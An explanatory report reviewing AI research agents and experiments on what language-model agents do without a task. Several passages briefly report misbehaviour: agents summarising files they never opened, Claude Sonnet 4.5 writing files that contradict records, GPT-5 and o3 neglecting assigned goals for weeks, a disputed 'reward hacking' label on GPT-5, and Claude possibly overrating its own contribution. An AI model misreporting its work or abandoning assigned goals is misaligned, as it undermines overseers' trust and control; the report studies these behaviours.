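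The original proposal included tests on established sets of language problems and on machine translation, as well as comparisons with rival methods. In the finished paper, the system tested the penalty only on artificial arithmetic expressions. The reviewers liked the paper, but they asked for a wider range of tasks, which the system had originally planned, and a clearer reason why the penalty should help at all.

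Readers could not detect some of the paper's faults from the text alone. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can answer test questions from memory if it saw them in training, which undermines a study of how networks handle new combinations. The team also found a caption that misdescribed its graph. The score of 6.33 is therefore stronger evidence that the paper read like a reasonable workshop contribution than that the system had chosen a good question and answered it.

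Lu and colleagues also built an Automated Reviewer, a language model that reads a paper and recommends whether to accept it, so that they could compare many versions of the system without needing human reviewers. They tested it on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Its balanced accuracy in matching the conference's decisions, meaning the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66%, the same as when human committees are compared with each other.

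The Automated Reviewer was more lenient than human reviewers, so it would be a poor filter for weak ideas. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. When two human committees judged the same submissions to another conference in an earlier experiment, the corresponding figures were 17% and 52%.

The scores are more useful for comparing versions of the system. Papers scored higher when the system used newer models or made more attempts per paper, and Lu and colleagues expect the trend to continue. But each score covers a whole paper, so it can rise because the code and writing are better, even if the question is no more interesting. Lu and colleagues list "naive or underdeveloped ideas" among the system's common failures, and say it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas like the great conceptual leaps in science.

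### Systems that start from a scientist's question

Other research systems leave the broad question to a person and look for possible answers. Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis and colleagues, *Towards an AI co-scientist*, 2025) begins with a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Several copies of the Gemini model then propose hypotheses, criticise them and debate them in pairs. Each hypothesis gets a rating based on the results, much as chess players do from their games. The scientist can add ideas and criticism along the way.

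In one test, biologists asked the system how certain pieces of DNA that help spread antibiotic resistance get into many species of bacteria. The system's top-ranked explanation matched an answer they had already worked out in the laboratory but had not published. This is evidence that the system can find a good hypothesis, but not that it would have chosen the question, because the biologists had already spent years deciding that the question was worth asking.

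Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, makes more of the choices itself. A scientist gives it an objective and a set of data. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature. It records its findings in a shared summary and uses that to decide what to look into next, so it generates many narrower questions that no person wrote. Mitchener and colleagues, who presented the system in *Kosmos* (2025), had independent scientists check statements in its reports, 79.4% of which were judged accurate.

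The data set limits Kosmos as the game's rules limited Voyager. Kosmos can investigate any question that the data might answer, but it cannot run a new experiment when an interesting question needs one.

### Are the ideas any good?

The best-known early test was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated those ideas and a language model's without being told which were which. The raters found the model's ideas more novel on average than the researchers', but often less feasible.

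In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers tested how research ideas held up when people carried them out. They randomly assigned ideas from experts and from a model to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas were rated higher after execution. How novel an idea seemed on paper was a poor predictor of what the project would produce. This matters for The AI Scientist, which scores ideas for novelty and interest before it runs any experiment.

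Both tests used models that are now old. A more recent one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), is about carrying out research, not choosing it. The researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

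Two cases are too few to judge how good these agents are, but they show that an agent's study can disappoint experts even when the experts supplied the question. A weak paper from The AI Scientist is therefore not proof that its question was bad. The system may have designed the experiments or interpreted the results poorly.

Models have improved quickly at repeating work that has already been done. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model receives the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later.

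Anthropic has also compared its models with its own researchers on the smaller choice of which step to take next in a research session. According to a summary by gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If ties are rare, the best model was roughly even with the researchers in November and clearly ahead in April.

It is easier to test how well an AI system chooses the next step in a project than how well it chooses a topic. The project already has a purpose, there are a limited number of sensible next steps, and it soon becomes clear whether a step helped, whereas it may take years to tell whether a topic was worth studying. Anthropic considers choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends to be human strengths for now.

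### What the laboratories say about their own research

The companies that develop the most capable models also use them to do AI research, at a far larger scale than The AI Scientist. Public evidence about this work depends almost entirely on the companies' own "patchy, voluntary releases", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company uses this term for a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not include choosing the tasks. OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

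OpenAI wrote in its post *Research acceleration* that "People still set our research priorities", and that people also judge which ideas and results to pursue. Agents could still suggest ideas for people to choose from. The AI Scientist's team worked this way when it chose three ideas out of forty. People have less influence over the final choice if the machine wrote every option, and OpenAI gives no figure for how many ideas begin with its agents.

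OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher was also at its highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. These figures measure how much work people hand to agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds as much to the workday count as one that spends eight hours on a good one.

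Anthropic published a more detailed measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, on 17 September. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, devised the index's scale, which rates how far AI has taken over a piece of work. The descriptions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
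|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Under 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL1 and AL2 | Gives more limited help | Included above |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Works with no human involvement | None |

Anthropic published two of these shares, 26% at AL4 and more than 90% at AL3 or above. The figure for AL3 alone is the difference between them. The AL4 share had risen from below 1% in February.

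On this scale, "leads" means that Claude, Anthropic's model, does most of the work after a person has written the prompt, not that it decides what to research. At AL5, the system would identify the problem itself, decide what work it needs, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic says Claude has not reached AL5 in any area it measured. In this report's terms, the 26% covers instructed goals, although Claude may set many smaller goals for itself while pursuing them.

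To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at varying degrees of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The two copies might share blind spots, so if Claude tends to overestimate what it contributes, the second copy may not notice. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of a standard method. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify key metrics.

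Another internal study, which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covered in October, indicates how much direction the agents still need. Anthropic's agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as instructions, decisions or approvals. The share of interactive sessions that people devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The study covered the whole company, including lawyers and salespeople, so the figures may differ for research teams. But they suggest that people spend more of their time directing agents as the agents take over more of the work.

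The most independent check so far came in November from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey was of little use as evidence because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find such effects hard to judge.

For the new report, METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 on the company's own index of test results, or 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the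 acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but called that share highly uncertain.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and that progress does not yet depend on fully autonomous contributions, though it saw signs that these could soon matter more. This fits Anthropic's index, in which most of the work is at AL3, under close human direction. It also gives some outside support to the claim that people still choose what to study.

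The support is limited because Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than usual. Globaia notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and work on making models more capable. That division is one of the most important choices a laboratory makes about what to study.

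### Who sets what

In the table, the field is the general area of study, the question is the specific thing to find out, and the method is how to find it out.

| System | Field | Question | Method | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | People, through the program they supply | The model, by varying earlier ideas | The model, by changing the supplied program | The Automated Reviewer |
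| The AI Scientist, workshop papers | People, through the workshop's theme and a change to the prompt | The model proposed about forty, and people picked three | The models | People chose the best manuscripts, then workshop reviewers scored them |
| AI co-scientist | A scientist | A scientist writes the goal, and the models propose hypotheses | The models suggest experiments, and people run them | Contests between hypotheses, then laboratory results |
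| Kosmos | A scientist, through the data set | A scientist sets the objective, and the system adds narrower questions | The system | Scientists who checked its statements |
| Agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of the unpublished papers | The same authors | The agents | The same authors |
| OpenAI's research agents | People | People set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue | Agents, under human direction | People |
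| Claude at AL4 | People | People, through a high-level prompt | Mostly Claude | A human supervisor |

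## What do language-model agents do when nobody gives them a task?

The systems described so far all work under a standing objective that people wrote, such as discovering diverse things or producing a publishable paper. Several researchers have removed that objective to see what a language model does without one. They still have to give the model a prompt, because it produces text only in response to other text. Even "do what you want" is an instruction, and small differences in such instructions affect the results of the experiments below.

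### Agents that mostly read

The largest of these tests, *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), gave ten language models folders of files like those of a public office. One held a city's budget proposals, and the others held hospital staffing tables, a college's course records and water-quality data. An agent could list, read and write files, run simple programs, or stop. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it, so no new deadline or colleague's reply could prompt it to act.

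Apart from technical details, the system prompt was one of three sentences: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." or "You have no assigned task." Each model ran 15 times with each sentence in each of the four folders, for a total of 1,800 open-ended runs of at most 50 turns.

The agents read the office's records in 96.9% of those runs. In 80.3%, they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. In another 2.7%, they read at least five files and then stopped. Only 17% of the runs produced a file, and more than a third of those contained only filler, such as a file reading "hello world". In one typical run, Llama 3.1 8B spent 36 of its 50 turns listing folders, created four empty folders and wrote the same generic file three times.

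The models could write files. When asked in a fourth prompt for a short text file summarising the folder, they produced something in 86% of runs. But they read the records in only half of the runs with that prompt, so many agents summarised files they had not opened.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but the software gave it no way to contact a person. The set-up therefore caused some of the inactivity, and an agent with an email account might have asked somebody what to do.

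Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the kind of request a manager might send: "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." This changed little for nine of the ten models, which produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one of the folder's outstanding problems, such as a review awaiting a decision, in 87% of its runs. In 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers' provider no longer offered. Most of the other models were small or dated from 2025, so newer agents may be much less idle, though not necessarily more accurate.

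Developers can also make an agent idle on purpose. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a group of agents built on OpenClaw, software that runs a language model as a personal assistant. The default prompt included the words "You have no independent goals", a ban on seeking power or resources, and encouragement to stay silent when the agent had nothing to do. At first the agents did little except respond to messages, so the researchers changed the set-up.

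*GenericAgent* (2026) describes software that notifies an agent when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes, without giving it a task. In one overnight session, the agent chose its own tasks from built-in routines for checking and improving its system. The policy allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, but not payments or publishing. People had therefore set the kinds of task it could choose, much as they did in Voyager's prompt.

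### Projects, philosophy and calculators

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built agents that had no way to stop. Whenever the model finished a response, the software restarted it with its history and the note it had just written to itself. Each run lasted ten of these cycles. The agents could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not usually start conversations. They could not run programs.

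The system prompt contains the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also describes the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and includes the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". So the agents did have a very broad standing objective, to explore. The prompt also includes the phrase "You exist in cycles", which introduces the model's own existence as a subject before the agent has done anything.

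Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. He does not report an independent check of the sorting.

| Model | Temperature | Messages to the operator per run | What the three runs turned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 2.3 | Projects in all three |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.1 | 0.7 | Projects in all three |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0 | 2.0 | A project, experiments on itself, and philosophy |
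| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 5.3 | Philosophy in two, experiments on itself in one |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.2 | 8.3 | Experiments on itself in two, philosophy in one |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2 | 7.7 | Philosophy in all three |

In one of the seven projects, o3 studied how ants find routes by following chemical trails. It proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, and wrote a simulation. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced the code step by step in words and listed four bugs.

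In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it first read its stored description of itself, and it recorded the failed prediction as an "exciting discovery".

In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. One Claude Opus 4.1 run started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same once its owners have replaced every plank. It went on to theories of consciousness and concluded that its exchange with the operator had meaning because the exchange would end.

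The operator contributed to some of this. In the Gemini run, the operator said the purpose was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and then approved the agent's definition of emergence. The Opus agent reached its conclusion about endings after the operator wrote that the game could not be infinite "since I'm mortal". The three models that sent the most messages also spent all nine of their runs experimenting on themselves or writing philosophy about themselves. Talking to a person may have encouraged those subjects, or agents already writing about themselves may have had more to ask.

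Some models each kept to one pattern in every run, which suggests that the models probably do differ under this prompt. If the choice of model made no difference, and each run fell into a pattern at the overall rates of 7, 4 and 7 in 18, three or more of the six models would be perfectly consistent in only about 3% of such experiments.

The consistency across runs is weaker evidence that a model would make the same choice under another prompt. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, where a model nearly always picks its most probable continuation, so three runs mostly repeat one response and show little about the alternatives. A slightly different prompt might have made another response the most probable. However, Grok 4 took a different direction in each run, even at a temperature of 0.

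Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model with 4 billion weights, made plainer choices in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025). The study's software instructs the model to propose its own task whenever the user does not supply one, solve it, and store a summary for the next run. The system prompt also encourages the agent to be curious, read and understand the files around it, and write down its progress.

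Over several runs with no assigned task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square or perfect numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and the agent solved them well. Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to how common such exercises are in the model's training data.

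The agent was worse at remembering what it had done. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then proposed the same task again in the next run. It proposed the most varied tasks when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, the action and the outcome together.

User feedback also had only a temporary effect. When a user asked the agent to prefer certain tasks for their novelty, it adjusted its choice in the next run but did not save the request. These are qualitative observations of one model, and Nachkov and colleagues give no counts.

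### A free week in the AI Village

The agents in the AI Village have many more ways to act. AI Digest, which runs the project, gives models from several companies a computer each, with internet access, email and a shared group chat. It normally assigns the goals, such as raising money for charity, but its message for the week of 8 to 12 December 2025 was "Each agent: choose your own goal and pursue it!", according to its *Each agent* (2025).

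The message also told the agents not to continue the previous week's goal of forecasting the effects of AI. It suggested emptying their email inboxes as a side-quest, and mentioned that some agents had messages from people who wanted to get in touch.

The website's account of the week names eight agents:

- DeepSeek-V3.2 built a dashboard that displayed the village's activity in real time.
- Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to correspond with people about philosophy. Opus 4.5 also wrote to other copies of Claude about AI consciousness.
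- Claude Haiku 4.5 published analyses, as Sonnet 4.5 also did.
- GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked on emptying their inboxes and built elaborate systems for keeping track of contacts.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro catalogued what they took to be faults in their computers, under names such as "The Toast Blockade".

On the second day, one of the project's creators told the agents that most of these faults came from their own mistaken clicks and inputs. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a guide based on the principle that the environment is stable and the agents are clumsy. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to get one file from another agent.

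Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the participants, wrote this account, and the website carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. Sonnet 4.5 wrote most warmly about its close relative Opus 4.5, whose reflections it called "beautiful". The list of activities is probably more reliable than the judgements of quality, but confirming either would require checking the recorded sessions.

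The agents' choices look less free when compared with the organiser's message. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 took up the side-quest it suggested. The same sentence mentioned emails waiting for an answer, which may be why two Claude models wrote to people. The Gemini models' interest in faults also had a precedent. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that during an earlier competition to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly saved notes about interface errors in its memory, which led it to treat the next misclick as another fault.

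Tekofsky, who writes for the project, says the village proves that certain behaviours can occur but is not a controlled experiment. It has only one copy of each model, each with a single accumulated memory, and the agents influence each other. A fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might have chosen something else.

### How the choices compare with people's

None of these experiments has a human comparison, so it's hard to tell whether calculators or inbox-clearing are odd things to choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can learn to brew six potions. Each potion requires two or four ingredients in the right order, and some use finished potions as ingredients, so one recipe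 can help with another. The game has three phases:

1. In 12 practice trials, the game assigns each potion twice.
2. In 144 free trials, the player picks a potion, chooses its ingredients, and finds out whether the recipe was right.
3. In a surprise test, the game asks for each of the six potions four times, and also for two new ones whose recipes the player could work out from the others. The player receives no feedback.

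The human participants did not know about the test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes. Each model played a text version of the game 50 times. The prompt gave the rules but no instruction to learn all the potions or to succeed as often as possible. In the free trials it read, "Which potion would you like to create?"

To measure how widely a player spread its choices, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy,

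$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of free trials spent on potion $i$. The entropy is 0 if the player always picks the same potion, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ if the player picks all six equally often.

| Player | Correct while learning | Correct at test, six known potions | Chose the same potion as last time | Goal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.67 |
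| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1.41 |

The people worked through the potions, found recipes gradually, and then tended to rehearse them in rotation. Their scores were modest during learning and higher at test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B instead usually found one recipe, mostly an easy one with two ingredients, and brewed it repeatedly. This produces a high score during learning, but a player who knows one recipe in six scores only about 0.17 at test, plus a little from lucky guesses.

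Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated one potion, but usually one that it had never managed to brew. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, spread its choices widely and learned little.

Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like the people. It repeated its previous choice about as often as they did and chose easy potions at nearly the same rate, 62% against 61%. But it learned far more, its entropy was lower, and its test scores barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 against 0.32 for people. Some of that difference is expected, because 50 runs of one model are more like one person playing 50 times than like 50 different people.

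Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's pattern as "reward hacking", which means earning rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. That label seems too strong for a game whose prompt states no purpose. A model that treats the prompt as a request to make a potion, and makes one correctly 87% of the time, has done what it was asked to do. The result does show that the models did not set themselves the goal of learning everything, whereas most people did so without an instruction or a reward.

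The researchers tried several ways to make the models behave more like people. One prompt told them they were university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit. It hardly affected GPT-5, whose entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Gemini repeated its last choice in 33% of trials instead of 53%, and cycled through the whole set of potions about ten times per run, compared with twice for people. Both changes made it less like people. Asking the models to reason before they answered improved their scores but left GPT-5 fixed on one potion.

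Molinaro and colleagues also tested whether the text format caused these results by having GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments, play the human version through a web browser. It repeated its previous choice 84% of the time, often regardless of whether the recipe had worked, and averaged only 0.27 correct during learning. In a separate game about filling fishing nets, the instructions did set a goal, to score as many points as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still kept to its first choice throughout 30 of 40 runs, even though switching to another catch was often better.

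The website Picbreeder offers a larger and less tidy comparison. From 2008 to about 2016, people used it to breed pictures from small neural networks. A visitor picked one or more favourites from a set of pictures, and the software produced altered versions to choose from next. Visitors could publish their results for others to start from. The process produced faces, cars and skulls that nobody had set out to make.

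Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, replaced the visitors with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In each session the model chose among 15 pictures in each of 20 rounds, then published one. Each experiment ran for 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents in the AI Picbreeder experiment had no target picture, but the prompt in the paper told them what kind of picture to aim for: "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." It also fixed the share of time the agent should work in grey. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes the agents as having "no target image and no explicit definition of what counts as progress". The first half of that description is fair,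 but the second doesn't fit the goal stated in the prompt.

Even with that guidance, the agents produced dozens of minor variations on a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. They kept starting from the same published pictures and moved in smaller steps than people had. One series of pictures by people went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. A comparable series by the models went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often filled the archive with mushroom shapes.

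To add variety, Earle and colleagues then replaced a quarter of the agent's selections with random ones, which made the archive somewhat more diverse and left the pictures about as recognisable. More randomness made the pictures harder to recognise. The researchers also had a language model write up to 1,000 personality traits and gave each session one. With 1,000 traits, the archive scored 0.734 for the variety of things depicted, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. But 10 to 20% of the pictures in these archives were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, and Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns mislead the models that describe and choose the pictures.

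The traits were not supposed to include explicit goals, but some functioned as goals anyway. An agent whose trait was to search for the dry red of terracotta clay produced many nearly identical red squares.

### Where the choices come from

The same model can behave very differently under two prompts that both let it do what it wants, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in two of these experiments. In Kozachek and Srivastava's office folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. In Szeider's experiment, it spent all three runs on philosophy or experiments on itself. There it had no office files, the software kept restarting it, and the prompt described it as an explorer that exists in cycles. The model's preferences alone could not explain both results.

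Randomness settings can also change a model's choices. At a temperature of 1, Centaur spread its choices over the potions, with an entropy of 1.41. When Molinaro and colleagues set the temperature to 0, its entropy fell to 0.01, so it chose the same potion nearly every time. Most of the other models behaved much as before.

Models behave differently even when they receive the same prompt. In Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs in office folders, the share that produced a file or a self-chosen task ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although more than half of Apertus's runs contained only filler. The same ten models ranked similarly in 750 open-ended runs in a nearly empty folder, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean the same order. Individual rates still differed considerably between the two settings. Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 49.3% of runs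 in the nearly empty folder and 33.9% in the office folders, while Qwen2.5 7B did so in 0% and 18.3%, respectively.

Memory is a second influence, separate from a model's preferences, because whatever an agent has stored becomes part of its next prompt. This explains the repeated tasks of Nachkov and colleagues' agent and probably the Gemini models' week of imaginary faults. In the Picbreeder study, agents that could not see any earlier round published many duplicates. Agents that saw one earlier round published fewer, but those that saw ten produced large numbers of nearly identical soda cans. Earle and colleagues suggest that a long history can reinforce whatever the agent has already settled on.

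Szeider's study directly tests how much the history alone affects a model's answers, although he designed the test for another purpose. After the tenth cycle, he asked each agent to rate its own level of experience from 1, for none, to 10, for the equivalent of a mature human mind. He then gave each history to the other models and asked them the same question. Grok 4 rated its own runs at 1.0, but gave an average of 9.3 when it continued from Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 never averaged more than 3.7 on any model's history. Grok's answers depended more on the history than on its weights, while GPT-5's depended mainly on its weights. The ratings don't show whether any of the models has experiences, since the same history could receive anything from 1 to 9.

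Differences in memory do not explain the potion results. People in that game have to remember failed recipes, while the models could see every earlier trial, so Molinaro and colleagues shortened the models' visible history to as few as 12 of the 188 trials. The models' scores fell, but their choices of potion hardly changed.

Training text probably explains the calculators and palindrome checkers. It could also explain the philosophy, because people have written a great deal about whether machines are conscious, and a prompt about an artificial agent that exists in cycles resembles the opening of much of that writing. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' architecture, and does not claim that they show self-awareness.

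A model's training text does less to explain why it brews one potion 100 times. To test whether the alchemy story caused the repetition, the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves in one version and with invented words such as "dax" and "blicket" in another. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B still fixed on one goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in the acrobatic version, with 0.45 correct while learning compared with 0.07 with potions, but it kept repeating its choice.

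The remaining candidate is post-training, in which developers train a model further to follow instructions and answer in a certain style. It would explain why so many agents in the office folders wrote that they needed an instruction, and why GPT-5 returned to a recipe that worked. An assistant that developers reward for completing requests has little practice at deciding which requests are worth making. Nachkov and colleagues make the same point about their model, which had probably never been trained to propose tasks, and they expect such training to help.

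Post-training might also produce the differences in character between companies' models. In Szeider's runs, OpenAI's models always chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. In the AI Village, months later and with newer versions, the OpenAI models built systems for tracking contacts, and two of the three named Claude models wrote to people about philosophy. The OpenAI models sometimes pursued their own projects even when told to do something else. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets.

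The agreement is suggestive, but it rests on three runs per model in one case and a single copy of each model in the other. It also did not extend to simpler choices, since the Claude model that corresponded about philosophy in the village took the first potion on the list in the alchemy game. None of these experiments gave a model the same prompt before and after post-training, a comparison that could separate a character its developers gave it from habits it picked up from text.

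## Are self-chosen goals instructed or intrinsic?

Language models left without a task draw on their prompts, memories and training, and nobody has measured how much each contributes, so people can describe the same choice in opposite ways. When GPT-4 told Voyager's character to make a copper sword, which Minecraft did not have, one observer could say GPT-4 was following Wang and colleagues' rule about better equipment. Another could say the sword was GPT-4's own idea, since nobody had asked for it and anyone who knew the game would have ruled it out. Researchers have defended both kinds of description. Older work on software agents suggests a third, which depends on whether the agent has motives of its own.

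### Instructed all the way up

One can argue that such goals are instructed because each one traces back to a person. GPT-4 proposed the sword because the software prompted it for the next task. Researchers had written the loop that sends this prompt whenever a task ends, as well as the objective in the prompt. The system never started anything by itself, because GPT-4 proposes tasks only when someone runs the loop.

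Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe even very autonomous robots in similar terms. Some robots find their own way to do an assigned task, and others also set themselves sub-goals. The most autonomous keep learning throughout their working lives and discover goals their designers never listed. Van Lier and colleagues write that even these robots have an assigned "meta-task", to learn as much as possible. They regard setting one's own final goals as a feature of human autonomy and leave it out of their discussion. Antunes, Nunes and Coelho, in *The Geometry of Desire*, take a similar view of software agents. They call desire the key connection between agents and their creator, and conclude that societies of agents are never truly autonomous.

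Experience with prompts supports this position. When Smyth and Suglia gave a Voyager-like agent an objective about building, it proposed structures to build. The AI Scientist's developers rewrote a prompt to steer its second batch of ideas towards fields such as finance and agriculture. If a person can redirect all of a system's later goals by editing a few sentences, it is hard to deny that the person controls them.

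But being in charge of goals is different from specifying them. Van Lier and colleagues point out that a designer's constraints may settle the content of a robot's behaviour or only its form. A driverless train follows rules that specify what to do in each case, whereas a general rule such as "learn something new" leaves open which goals the system will set. Voyager's rules were mostly general, and they fitted thousands of tasks besides the copper sword. They explain why the agent had some task involving equipment, but not why it had that particular one.

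### Goals the agent generates and rewards

Colas and colleagues' work on autotelic agents, which set and reward their own goals, suggests instead that self-chosen goals are intrinsic. Suppose two robot arms run the same code, and one happens to learn early on how to push a cube. Their success rates now differ, so they pick different goals to practise. Because the code is the same, the difference must come from what each arm has done, and you would have to examine an arm's records to explain why it is pushing a cube to the left. No person tells the arm whether it has succeeded. On this view the goal belongs to the arm, even though an engineer wrote its code.

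The difficulty is that engineers can build this kind of ownership into almost anything. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes a "self-driven" household agent with an "intrinsic value system". Its designers started from the psychologist Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which has ten categories, including achievement and hedonism, and reduced them to seven dimensions suited to a home. A vector $\Delta\mathbf{V}_t$ records how much the world changes on each dimension at step $t$. A second vector, $\mathbf{w}$, holds the agent's "persona", meaning how much each dimension matters to it. The agent's total gain from a series of actions is

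$$\sum_t \mathbf{w} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{V}_t$$

Suppose an agent picks whichever activity it values more. Tidying a room adds 5 units of cleanliness, and reading adds 2 units of knowledge. With invented weights of 0.2 for cleanliness and 0.8 for knowledge, tidying is worth 1.0 and reading 1.6, so the agent reads. If someone swaps the weights, tidying is worth 4.0 and reading 0.4, so the agent tidies. In both cases the agent does what it values, but whoever set the weights determined which activity it values more.

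### Goals that come from the agent's own motivations

In the 1990s, computer scientists studying software agents asked what makes a goal an agent's own. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, sort things into objects, agents and autonomous agents. A cup on a desk is an object. When someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, because it now serves a goal. Goals can pass along a chain, for example from a person to a program to a robot, but the chain has to start somewhere. Luck and d'Inverno start it with motivations, which are desires or preferences that give rise to goals. Greed, for instance, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. An autonomous agent is an agent with motivations.

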